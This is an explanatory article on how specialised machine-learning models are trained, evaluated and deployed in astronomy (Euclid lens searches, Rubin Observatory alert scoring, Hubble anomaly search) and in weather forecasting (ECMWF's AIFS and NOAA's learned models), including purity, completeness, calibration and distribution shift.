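# Specialised machine-learning models for scientific data: where they are used and what limits them

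## What does a specialised model do with scientific data?

In the sciences, a specialised model is a machine-learning model that researchers build for one task or one kind of data, such as picking out a rare sort of galaxy in telescope images or predicting how a protein folds. Machine-learning models learn from examples instead of following rules that someone has written down. A training procedure compares the model's output with examples whose answers are already known, and uses the comparison to set a large number of adjustable values in the model, called weights. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude come from the same family of methods, but their makers train them on very broad collections of text and images, and people use them for almost any task.

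Scientists build specialised models mainly because they have too much data to look at. *Decoding complexity through machine learning is redefining scientific discovery* (Vinuesa, Cinnella and colleagues, 2026) describes research facilities that produce terabytes or even petabytes of data, more than traditional analysis can handle. Euclid, a European Space Agency space telescope, will image 1.5 billion galaxies. According to *The revolution in strong lensing discoveries from Euclid* (Lines, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest projects in which people inspected such images by eye covered hundreds of thousands.

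### The jobs

Some models pick out rare items from large volumes of data. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest Euclid search for strong gravitational lenses, which are massive galaxies that bend the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or rings. Neural networks scored 68 million objects, then volunteers and experts checked the most promising and identified 15,072 high-confidence candidates.

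Other models classify, assigning a label to each item. Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, trained models to sort 3.65 million sources into galaxies, stars and quasars (the very bright cores of distant galaxies), mostly from their brightness in several colour bands. Models can also estimate a number, such as redshift, the stretching of light from which astronomers infer distance. *J-PLUS* (2026) supplies both classes and redshifts for 79 million sources.

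A forecasting model takes the present state of a system, such as the atmosphere, and predicts a later one. A related type, the emulator, reproduces the output of a slower physical simulation. Offner (2026), in *AI Reaches for the Stars*, describes the chemistry of star-forming gas as a promising case for emulators, because a direct calculation has to cover both reactions that can take seconds and the processes that depend on them, which run for thousands of years. Other models predict a property from a sequence. Awad (2025), in *Types of AI and their use in science*, gives the example of AlphaFold 3, which predicts a protein's structure from its chain of amino acids.

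These jobs overlap. A lens finder, for example, is a classifier with two classes, one of them extremely rare, and that rarity matters more than almost any other feature of the task.

### Training and testing

Training needs labels, the known answers that go with the examples, and labels come from an instrument, an expert or a simulation. Sadeghi and Karami took theirs from spectra, which record light by wavelength in enough detail to tell a quasar from a galaxy. No such supply exists for strong lenses. *Enhancing deep-learning models* (Fogliardi, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) describes a lens finder for Euclid. Some of its real training examples came from 14 specialists grading 2,245 candidates by eye. The specialists often disagreed, and the team threw out many doubtful cases. A test score measures only agreement with the labels, so errors in the labels also affect the score.

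Simulated images make up for the shortage of real examples. Fogliardi and colleagues trained first on 10,096 simulated lenses and then on 1,478 real ones. When they skipped the simulated stage, the purity of the network that used only visible light fell by 84%, averaged over the range where a search recovers at least three quarters of the lenses. But simulated images never quite match real ones, and Lines and colleagues warn that a network can learn to rely on small details, such as noise patterns, that have nothing to do with lensing.

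The non-lenses need to be chosen just as carefully, because ordinary galaxies would make the task too easy. Of the 4,672 that Fogliardi and colleagues used in the second stage, 4,200 were objects that earlier models and then volunteers had judged to be likely lenses before experts rejected them.

Before training a model, researchers divide the labelled examples into separate sets. A model with millions of weights can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still do badly on new data, a failure known as overfitting, so researchers need to measure its accuracy on examples that were not used in training. Sadeghi and Karami put 2,556,617 sources into a training set, 547,846 into a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and 547,847 into a test set, which they used once for each set of inputs they tried. The test score will still be too high if the model receives information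 in training that it would lack in real use, a problem known as data leakage.

Training itself is repeated correction. The model processes a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and the procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For classification the usual choice is the cross-entropy,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n$$

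where $N$ is the number of examples and $p_n$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $n$. A correct label with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes weigh most. For estimating a quantity, a common loss is the average squared difference between the estimate and the label.

Fogliardi and colleagues trained the model in batches of 100 images, for up to 40 passes through the real examples, and kept the version that did best on the validation set by a measure other than loss. When non-lenses far outnumber lenses, a model can reach a low loss by scoring nearly all the non-lenses close to zero, even if it ranks the few real lenses poorly.

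The model gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and people choose the threshold above which an image counts as a candidate. In the Euclid lens search, a threshold of about 0.73 cut 67 million images to 68,021, which contained 79% of the lenses in the final catalogue that had a matching image. A lower threshold would have caught some of the remaining 21%, but people would have had to inspect many more images. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, explain that they set the cut-offs partly by how many objects people could inspect, roughly 100,000 for the volunteers' first round.

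### Purity, completeness and the problem of rare objects

Purity and completeness measure the effect of a threshold. Purity, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of selected items that the model labelled correctly. Completeness, or recall, is the share of real items that the model selects.

$$\text{purity} = \frac{\text{true finds}}{\text{true finds} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{true finds}}{\text{true finds} + \text{misses}}$$

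On Sadeghi and Karami's test set, the best model found 95.9% of the 86,175 quasars, and 96.3% of the objects it labelled as quasars were quasars.

Both figures look excellent, and quasars made up about 16% of that test set. Strong lenses are another matter: roughly one massive galaxy in 10,000 is a lens. Take 1,000,000 galaxies, of which 100 are lenses and 999,900 are not. A classifier that finds 95% of the lenses and wrongly flags 1% of everything else returns 95 lenses and 9,999 false alarms. Its purity is 95 divided by 10,094, or about 0.9%. An astronomer working through the list would look at more than a hundred images for each lens. Yet the classifier gives the right answer for 99% of the galaxies. (A program that answered "not a lens" every time would be right for 99.99% of them and find nothing.)

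The false-alarm rate, the share of non-lenses that the model flags, controls the outcome. With completeness fixed at 95%:

| False-alarm rate | Lenses found | False alarms | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If $\pi$ is the share of real items in the data, $c$ the completeness and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

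$$\text{purity} = \frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Sadeghi and Karami applied this rule to their quasar classifier. At a completeness of 90%, it had a false-alarm rate of 0.11%, which gives a purity of 99.5% if about a fifth of the sources are quasars and 96.2% if 3% are. If only one source in 10,000 is a quasar, the same formula gives a purity of about 8%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A published purity therefore means little unless the share of real items in the data is also known.

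A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. *Reducing False Positives in Strong-Lens Searches* (2026) gives rates of 1.6% to 2.0% for its two best single networks, at 90% completeness on real survey images, and 1.1% for seven networks combined. Searches get well below that by accepting lower completeness. In an earlier and smaller Euclid search, where about one object in 2,000 was a lens, *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine E* (2025) reports a purity of 52% from networks and volunteers together, at a completeness of 50%. By the formula, these figures imply a false-alarm rate near 0.02%.

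Purity is fairly easy to measure, since people can inspect what the model selected. Completeness is harder because the missed items are among the millions that nobody inspected. Holloway and colleagues sent volunteers 50,000 images picked at random, regardless of score, and used the lenses found among them to estimate how many the search had missed.

### Calibration

It is tempting to read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. That reading holds only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. To check, researchers sort test predictions into bins by confidence and compare two averages in each bin $B_m$: the confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of correct answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. In a perfectly calibrated model the two are equal in every bin. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number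 of predictions $|B_m|$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Deep networks, which have many layers, tend to be over-confident, and later designs have only partly corrected this, as *V-ECE* (2026) notes. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence will be right, but *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that this gives no way of telling which ones.

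Recalibration also has little effect on purity. Sadeghi and Karami recalibrated their classifier and cut its calibration error from 0.0052 to 0.0004, but purity at 90% completeness changed by at most 0.0001. Recalibration changes the objects' scores but not their order, so the same objects stay at the top of the list.

For rare objects, the larger problem is the proportion of each class in the training set. *AgileLens* (2026), on another Euclid lens finder, points out that predicted probabilities reflect these proportions and not those in the sky. Suppose a model is well calibrated on equal numbers of lenses and non-lenses, and it scores an image at 0.9. In that balanced set, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a lens. In the sky, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

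This kind of correction is routine where the true proportions are known or can be estimated. *J-PLUS* applies one because its training sample contained too few stars. The correction assumes that the members of each class look the same in both samples, but Sadeghi and Karami found that this assumption fails in general. Holloway and colleagues used a more laborious method. They ran their networks over a trial patch of 50 square degrees, had people inspect the high-scoring objects, and measured the purity of each network's ranking. The same score from two networks could correspond to quite different purities.

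### Deployed or only demonstrated

A model is deployed when it runs routinely in a pipeline whose output scientists or the public rely on. It is demonstrated when its makers have run it once, on data they chose, to get the results in a paper. These terms describe how a model is used, so a deployed model may be worse than one that has only been demonstrated.

A published demonstration does not show how well a model will work in use, partly because its test set is smaller and tidier than the real data. Fogliardi and colleagues, unusually, report results on both for the same lens-finding networks. On the test set, the chance that a randomly chosen lens scored higher than a randomly chosen non-lens was 0.994, both for a network using visible-light images and for one that added infrared colours. Across all 67 million survey images, it was 0.83 and 0.84 respectively. The ranking of the two networks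 also changed. On the test set, the visible-light network was twice as good by average precision, a summary of purity across all levels of completeness. In the survey, the colour network recovered 10,395 lenses against 9,650 for the same number of images inspected. The survey figures are also imperfect, since the catalogue of known lenses came from the same search and is not an independent census. Still, the team's explanation that a test set cannot hold the full variety of things that resemble a lens is plausible.

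Demonstrations may also use simplified problems. Offner observes that many proof-of-concept studies of learned simulators work with swinging pendulums or smooth two-dimensional flows, and that success there may not carry over to the extreme conditions inside stars and galaxies. New data can also differ from the data used in a paper, which is called distribution shift. Sadeghi and Karami saw the purity of a quasar classifier fall from 97% to 6% when they applied it to sources from another survey.

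## Where do these models run in astronomy?

Astronomers use models at most stages between the telescope and the published catalogue, including estimating redshifts from galaxies' colours. One of the most heavily used is at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs the southern sky night after night and announces any changes. A small neural network scores the changes within minutes, without a person checking them first. Rubin's ten-year survey began at the end of June 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026).

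### From a new image to an alert

Every 40 seconds at night, the telescope photographs another patch of sky and sends the image to a data centre in California. Software there subtracts a template from the new image. The template combines earlier images of the same patch taken through the same colour filter, so whatever has stayed the same cancels out. An exploding star, a moving asteroid or a star of changing brightness leaves a spot in the difference image, and the software records a candidate detection wherever a spot is at least about five times the noise level.

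The template never matches the new image exactly, so the subtraction also leaves false detections where nothing has happened. Rubin Observatory's *Recalculate reliability scores* lists bright stars and correlated noise as the main causes. *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (Gandhi, Mahabal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated images for NASA's Roman Space Telescope, one standard detection program produced about 380 false detections for each real one, and another produced 194.

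Fixed rules remove the obvious cases. According to Rubin Observatory's *Filtering and Reliability Scoring*, the software rejects cosmic-ray hits, known satellites, and detections that touch saturated pixels, the edge of the image or the spikes of light around bright stars.

A neural network then gives each detection a reliability score between 0 and 1, and detections that score below 0.5 are not processed further. *Performance of Machine-Learned Reliability Scoring for Image Differencing* (Acero-Cuellar, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes three small cutouts, each 51 pixels square, from the template, the new image and the difference image. Three layers slide filters of 5 by 5 pixels across the cutouts to detect local patterns, and two further layers combine the results into the score. The team kept the network small because Rubin has to be able to send out 98% of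 its alerts within 60 seconds of reading out the camera. The network must also run fast enough on ordinary processors, according to *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026).

The rest go out as public alerts. Rubin Observatory issued 800,000 on the first night, 24 February 2026, and eventually expects up to seven million a night. It can issue alerts only where it has a template, and in November Rubin Observatory's *Recent data releases* (2026) still described template coverage as evolving. Repairs also interrupt the alerts. A fault in the camera's cooling system kept the telescope idle for eleven nights. The *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) then reported 23,301 good detections from the 17 images that went through alert processing that week.

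Nobody can read millions of alerts, so they go first to brokers, online services that sort and redistribute them. A broker compares each alert with catalogues of known objects, applies its own models to predict what the object is, and lets astronomers filter for the kinds they study. According to *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (2026), a trial model at the broker ALeRCE sorts the cutouts into five classes: active galactic nucleus (a feeding black hole at a galaxy's centre), variable star, supernova, asteroid or bogus. Lasair, a British broker, instead assigns a category by matching the alert's position against catalogues. Astronomers need this sorting because telescope time is short. According to Stevance (2025), transients, which are objects that appear and then fade, far outnumber the chances to observe them again.

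### Variable stars and the training set

Astronomers use machine-learning classifiers to separate real detections from artefacts. *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (2025) reports that earlier classifiers were more than 99% accurate, but that researchers usually have to build a new labelled training set for each survey.

The observatory had to train the first version of the network before the main camera had produced any images. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues trained it on simulations, then on images from a smaller commissioning camera to which they had added artificial stars. On test data of the same kind, the network reached 98.9% purity and 97.0% completeness. On real detections from the commissioning camera, at a threshold of 0.5, it kept 93.5% of 5,988 detections of Solar System objects and 73.7% of 99 transients, but only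 3.5% of 316 detections of variable stars.

The training set contained no variable stars. An artificial star inserted at a random position usually lands on empty sky, so the difference image shows a clean new point of light. A variable star is already in the template, so subtraction leaves a small remainder at the position of a bright star, where bad subtractions occur. If the star has faded since the earlier images, the remainder is negative. The training set also had no negative detections, and the network scored all such detections below 0.5.

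The project knew about the gap. In the Rubin forum thread *Real/bogus classification for variable stars*, kkruszynska asked about the accuracy, which was quoted as 4% at the time, and was told that a better model would probably not be ready for the first alerts. But a retrained version went live six days before those alerts.

In November 2025 Rubin put 242,391 actual detections on Zooniverse, a website where the public helps with research, and asked volunteers to mark each one as real or bogus. The team weighted the votes by each volunteer's record on detections that experts had also labelled, kept only the labels on which the votes had settled, and retrained the network on 13,178 of them. The table compares the three versions of the network on the same test, which uses artificial stars inserted into images from the main camera. Each percentage is for the threshold at which purity and completeness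 are equal.

| Version | In the alert system from | Examples used in training | Purity and completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | September 2025 | Simulations and inserted stars | 87% |
| 0.2 | 18 February 2026 | Version 0.1, retrained on volunteers' labels | 82% |
| 0.3 | 9 July 2026 | Version 0.1, retrained on volunteers' labels and inserted stars | 84% |

The retrained versions do slightly worse on this test, which is unsurprising because the first version trained mostly on inserted stars. Version 0.2 also learned a bias from its labels, scoring faint detections low because people tend to label them bogus. Mixing inserted stars back into the training data for version 0.3 reduced this bias. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues now expect better training data to help more than a more complex network.

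On real detections with volunteers' labels, version 0.3 reaches 93.1% for both purity and completeness. Rubin's own requirement is a purity of 95% with a completeness of 90%. The network meets it on this test, but only at thresholds between 0.808 and 0.833, far above the cut-off of 0.5 in the live system. (The test is somewhat harsher than the requirement, because it includes fainter detections.)

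That average is a poor guide to performance on variable stars, because Solar System objects make up almost 80% of the real examples and nearly all of them score close to 1. Only about 10% of the real examples are variable objects that match the catalogue of Gaia, a European satellite that mapped the stars. Detections matched to Gaia stars still tend to get low scores. For many of them a low score is correct, since most of the bogus examples are also Gaia matches, usually bad subtractions. But Acero-Cuellar and colleagues do not report repeating the test on the 316 variable-star detections, so it is unclear how much retraining has fixed the original fault. Some variable stars are probably still missing from the alerts, and a broker cannot recover a detection that Rubin has already discarded.

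### A second filter at Lasair

Lasair's *r0b* documentation describes the opposite problem, that too many artefacts still get through. It calls the reliability score very useful for a first cut, but "not sufficient to create a clean enough stream" for people who study transients.

Part of the reason may be the rarity of real sources, a problem that also affects lens searches. The volunteers' test set held equal numbers of real and bogus detections, but the live stream may not. A network with 93.1% purity and completeness on such a set wrongly passes 6.9% of artefacts. If ten artefacts reached it for every real source, it would pass 69 artefacts for every 93 real sources, and purity would fall to 57%. Rubin's true ratio could be better or worse than ten to one.

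Lasair uses a second classifier, r0b, which combines the reliability score with other information in the alert. It scores only objects that have at least two detections, a reliability score above 0.5, and a catalogue match that does not rule out a supernova or similar event. Its developer trains it on the live stream by active learning, in which the model's output helps determine which examples a person labels next. The documentation warns users not to rely on the scores for asteroids or active galactic nuclei.

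Astronomers adopted r0b quickly. Lasair's public list of filters includes an r0b-based filter, dated the day after the first alerts, for slow transients in the centres of galaxies. The developer planned further changes through March 2026 and promised a paper later in the year. In June the documentation still gave no accuracy figures, so it remains unknown how much r0b improves on Rubin's score alone.

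Scientists who work with the alerts also add their own cuts. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) uses alerts from eleven nights in July and October. After the usual cuts on reliability and image quality, it applies a rule that needs no machine learning, removing detections from any spot where Rubin made more than two. An asteroid moves, so Rubin should rarely detect it more than twice in the same place. Only four of the 6,793 detections close to a catalogued asteroid came from such a spot, compared with a quarter of all the detections that Rubin had not linked to a known object.

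### The Euclid lens search

In the Euclid telescope's search for strong gravitational lenses, neural networks only select which galaxies people will look at. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1): The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A*, Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues (2025) report the first large search. They had about six weeks to search 63 square degrees, or 0.45% of the planned surveys.

| Stage | Number of objects |
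|---|---|
| Sources in the data release | 29,767,644 |
| Left after cuts on brightness and image quality | 1,086,556 |
| Shown to volunteers | 115,329 |
| Shown to experts | 7,362 |
| Graded as probable or confident lenses | 497 |

A brightness cut before any machine learning removed about 90% of the galaxies and about 25% of the lenses. Five networks with different designs and training data then ranked the remaining galaxies. Volunteers on the Space Warps website saw the top 10,000 galaxies from each network, or the top 20,000 from the two that were doing best, plus 40,000 galaxies picked at random.

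About 1,800 volunteers made 857,278 classifications. Roughly one image in ten was a test with a known answer, and from these the system estimated two skills for each person: $s_L$, the share of lenses that the person recognises, and $s_N$, the share of non-lenses that the person correctly rejects. Each galaxy started with a probability of 0.0005 of being a lens. A vote of "lens" then changed the odds as follows:

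$$\frac{P}{1-P} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{P}{1-P}\times\frac{s_L}{1-s_N}$$

A vote of "not a lens" multiplies the odds by $(1-s_L)/s_N$ instead. If a volunteer has both skills at 0.9, a "lens" vote multiplies the odds by 9 and a "not a lens" vote multiplies them by 1/9. Five "lens" votes from such volunteers raise the probability that a galaxy is a lens from 0.05% to about 97%. A newcomer starts with both skills at 0.5, which makes both factors 1, so their votes have no effect until they have classified some test images. Rubin's team used a modified version of this method for its volunteers' labels.

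Experts then graded the volunteers' best candidates and, regardless of the volunteers' ratings, the top 1,000 galaxies from each network. Ten astronomers scored each image, giving three points for a confident lens, two for a probable one and one for a possible one. The average score, corrected for how generous each expert tended to be, determined the grade. The experts found 250 confident and 247 probable lenses. Of the candidates the volunteers had sent to them, 26% received one of those two grades.

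Even these are still only candidate lenses. Walmsley and colleagues tried to reproduce 488 of them with a physical model of a lens bending light. The fit worked for 374, but 59 of those then looked unlikely to be lenses.

The best network, Zoobot, put 163 lens candidates in its top 1,000 galaxies, according to the paper's conclusions (an earlier section gives 143). A random 1,000 galaxies would contain fewer than one on average. Zoobot is a foundation model, which means it was trained on a broad body of data before being adapted to a specific task. Its makers first trained it on questions about the shapes of galaxies in real telescope images, then adapted it to find lenses.

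Pearce-Casey and colleagues had earlier invited Euclid scientists to run their networks on early images of a field in the constellation Perseus, and compared the results with an expert search of the same field. All but one team had trained on purely simulated images. Their networks found simulated lenses very well, but on the real images no network reached a purity above about 11%. Walmsley and colleagues think the simulations probably lacked the full variety of real galaxies, lenses and artefacts, so for the later search they trained on images of real galaxies with simulated lenses painted in.

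The 16% yield from the top 1,000 candidates is hard to compare with the 11% yield because the two searches may have differed in threshold and in the share of lenses among the galaxies searched. In both, most of the galaxies a network selected were not lenses, and people had to remove them.

The 40,000 random galaxies included 31 lenses, which implies about 837 among all the galaxies searched. The full search found about 500, so its completeness was about 60%. The networks had ranked 21 of the 31 high enough for inspection, which suggests a second estimate of 66%. One lens that a scientist later found by chance had a best rank of about 70,000 out of a million, which was still far below the cut-off.

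The scientists then retrained the networks on the lenses they had just found. *Revisiting the ESA Euclid Q1 search*, by Vincken and Ecker, describes a second pass over the same sky, in which volunteers checked about 6,000 galaxies newly flagged by a retrained network. Some of the new finds were edge-on or off-centre systems. The scientists also corrected a mistake in the original cuts, which had removed bright nearby galaxies along with the stars. Together, the two changes produced more than 50 further candidates. Vincken and Ecker give no separate figure for retraining, but even if it produced all of these candidates, most of the roughly 300 lenses that the first search is thought to have missed have still not been found.

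Walmsley and colleagues forecast about 7,000 high-confidence candidates from Euclid's next data release if the method stayed the same. The 2026 search found more than twice as many, but it used different networks and a different selection of galaxies, so the increase doesn't measure how much the networks improved.

### Unusual objects in the Hubble archive

An anomaly search looks for images that differ from the rest in some interesting way. Nobody can list those ways in advance, whereas the makers of a lens finder can describe their target and give examples. An ordinary classifier is poorly suited to anomaly searches because it has to fit every image into a class it already has. In the Euclid lens search, some networks misclassified odd galaxies as lenses, probably because their training data contained nothing similar. Walmsley and colleagues let the experts mark such galaxies as "otherwise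 interesting".

Many of the statistical outliers in an image archive are satellite trails or detector faults, so someone has to decide which kinds of anomaly matter. *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025) describes a search with AnomalyMatch, a European Space Agency tool that uses this human judgement from the start. A person labels a small number of images as ordinary or anomalous, and the model trains on these and a large number of unlabelled images. When the model confidently classifies a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, that classification becomes the label for a heavily altered copy, so the model learns to ignore changes that don't matter. The model then ranks the archive's images by how likely they are to be anomalous, the person corrects mistakes among the top-ranked images, and training starts again.

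Searching the whole archive took two to three days of computing. The two astronomers who ran the search then checked the highest-ranked images by eye and confirmed more than 1,300 anomalies, over 800 of them new to the scientific literature. The new finds included 417 merging or interacting galaxies, 86 possible gravitational lenses and 18 "jellyfish" galaxies, which trail streams of gas. Most were rare types astronomers already knew, as one might expect from a method that learns from human labels.

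People made the decisions in the labelling and the final inspection, while the model reduced 99.6 million images to a number that two people could check. It is much harder to estimate how many anomalies the model ranked too low than it was in the Euclid search. About one image in 75,000 was a confirmed anomaly. If the true rate is close to that, a random sample of 40,000 images, the size that worked for Euclid, would contain less than one anomaly on average.

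## How are they used in weather forecasting and climate research?

The main European and American forecasting centres now run learned models every day alongside their physics-based ones. Forecasting centres have scored their forecasts for decades, so learned models could be judged against established baselines. Weather forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right. Climate researchers use closely related models, but they cannot check a projection for late this century in the same way.

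### From one state of the atmosphere to the next

A conventional forecast model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the physical equations for air motion, heat and moisture in steps of a few minutes. It uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud. Each forecast needs a supercomputer. A machine-learning model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather.

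Learned weather models usually get their data on past weather from a reanalysis, which combines old observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the whole atmosphere. The network needs a value at every grid point, and observations alone leave gaps, especially over the oceans. Most learned models use a reanalysis called ERA5. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes it as hourly estimates from 1940 onwards, on a grid with points about a quarter of a degree apart. ERA5 comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that also runs a leading physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

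ECMWF's learned model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, explain that it takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead:

$$x_{t+6\text{h}} = f(x_t,\; x_{t-6\text{h}})$$

Each state includes temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and surface conditions. Each prediction becomes an input for the next step, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. The run takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

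The team first trained the network on single six-hour steps from ERA5, covering 1979 to 2022. The inputs at this stage were always accurate, but in a real forecast the network soon works from its own slightly wrong outputs. The team therefore trained it further on chains of steps, gradually lengthening them from 6 to 72 hours, using ECMWF's operational data from 2016 to 2022.

### The starting state

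AIFS still depends on the physics-based system for its estimate of current weather conditions. ECMWF takes a recent short forecast and corrects it with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations, a process called data assimilation. AIFS and IFS both start their forecasts from the result, according to ECMWF (2025).

A change in the physics-based system can therefore cause errors in the learned one. Some time after its launch, AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any weather system, a fault that Pinnington calls "rain pox". An IFS upgrade had changed the soil moisture in the starting states, and the network had wrongly learned that soil moisture affects rainfall, when the main effect is of rainfall on soil moisture. ECMWF corrected the starting states, retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture, and released the corrected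 version in August 2025.

ECMWF caught the next such problem in testing. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in the existing AIFS's temperature forecasts near the ground rose by up to 20% when the model used starting states from the IFS upgrade planned for May 2026. They retrained the model partly on several months of trial data from the new system, which removed the problem except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic. *Farewell to the external AI models*, also from ECMWF, warns other organisations to expect similar effects if they run learned models from ECMWF's starting states.

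ECMWF is also experimenting with a network that forecasts directly from observations, without data assimilation. Pinnington says this could lead to faster warnings, but the network is still a demonstration.

### Ensembles

Small errors in the starting state grow as a forecast proceeds. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slight differences, and use their spread to measure uncertainty. If 10 of 50 forecasts predict a storm over a city, the estimated chance of a storm there is 20%.

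A network trained on squared error produces weather forecasts that are too smooth. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns and none on the other, and each town is equally likely to be hit. A forecast that picks one town has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 20² + 20² = 800 if it is wrong, or 400 on average. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns always has a squared error of 10² + 10² = 200. Training therefore favours the blurred forecast, even though it describes weather that will not happen.

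Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe an ensemble version of AIFS trained on a different loss, the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X-y| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|$$

Here $y$ is the observed outcome, $X$ and $X'$ are two ensemble members picked at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such picks. Lower scores are better, so the score favours ensembles whose members are close to the outcome and differ from one another. For either town in the example, an ensemble scores 10 if all its members forecast 10 mm, but 5 if half forecast 20 mm and half forecast no rain.

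The ensemble's 51 members differ because the software adds random noise inside the network, and because 50 of them start from slightly altered states that ECMWF already made for its physics-based ensemble. Lang and Magnusson suspect that reusing these states made the first version's members spread too widely at some upper levels. AIFS has smaller errors than IFS, so it may need smaller alterations.

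### How AIFS compares with the physics-based model

ECMWF made its AIFS model operational on 25 February 2025 and added the ensemble version on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). Both announcements mention gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, but Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that error fell by 5–15% for most variables in the medium range, which runs to about 15 days. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to an extra half a day to a day of warning at the same accuracy. AIFS also uses roughly a thousandth as much energy per forecast as a physics-based model.

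In Lang and Magnusson's evaluation, the learned ensemble was up to 25% better than the physics-based one for some variables, but worse for temperature high in the atmosphere and for wind speed near the ground. At short lead times, it could also look worse when ECMWF compared both ensembles with IFS analyses, its estimates of the actual state of the atmosphere, but not when it compared them with measurements from weather stations and balloons. An IFS analysis contains a short IFS forecast, so using it as the reference probably favours IFS slightly.

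Heavy rain remains a weakness. The single-forecast version predicts too few days with more than 10 mm, which Moldovan and colleagues attribute to smoothing and a coarser grid. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to parts of the southern Alps. The learned ensemble and the IFS ensemble both gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the amount of rain. The learned ensemble, which has a grid spacing of about 30 km compared with 9 km for IFS, underestimated it by more. Record-breaking events are also hard for learned models to predict because the training data contain nothing as extreme.

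Version 2 of AIFS, which added forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover, went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Clare and colleagues report wave-height errors about 10% lower than those of the upgraded IFS.

### Preventing negative rain

Nothing in an ordinary neural network prevents physically impossible output. Before its operational launch, AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall. It also forecast more convective rain, the kind that falls from rising warm air, than rain in total. Forecasters can set negative values to zero afterwards, but Moldovan and colleagues built the limits into the network's last layer, so that they also applied during training:

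$$\text{total rain} = \max(0,\,\eta) \qquad \text{convective rain} = \min\bigl(1,\max(0,\,c)\bigr)\times \text{total rain}$$

where $\eta$ and $c$ are the network's raw outputs. Convective rain can then never exceed the total.

The limit on total rain also made the forecasts more accurate. Without it, a forecast of −0.1 mm on a dry day is penalised as much in training as one of +0.1 mm, so the network has to output exactly zero and often produces drizzle instead. With the limit, any negative raw output counts as a correct forecast of no rain. The raw outputs were strongly negative over the Sahara and rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain.

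To isolate the effect of the limit on total rain, the team retrained the same model without it. The retrained model's rain forecasts were about as good as the older version's, so the limit accounts for most of the improvement in rain forecasts, which was up to 12%. In a similar experiment, most of the improvement for the upper atmosphere came from extra years of training data. The limits do not make the model conserve mass or energy. ECMWF extended the limits to the ensemble in version 2.

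### The American models

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three learned or partly learned weather forecasting systems on 17 December 2025 (ForecastWatch, *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models*, 2026). *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. AIGFS produces a single forecast. To build it, NOAA took Google DeepMind's trained GraphCast model and trained it further on data from NOAA's own physics-based system. A 16-day AIGFS forecast needs about 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based version does, though AIGFS uses a coarser grid.

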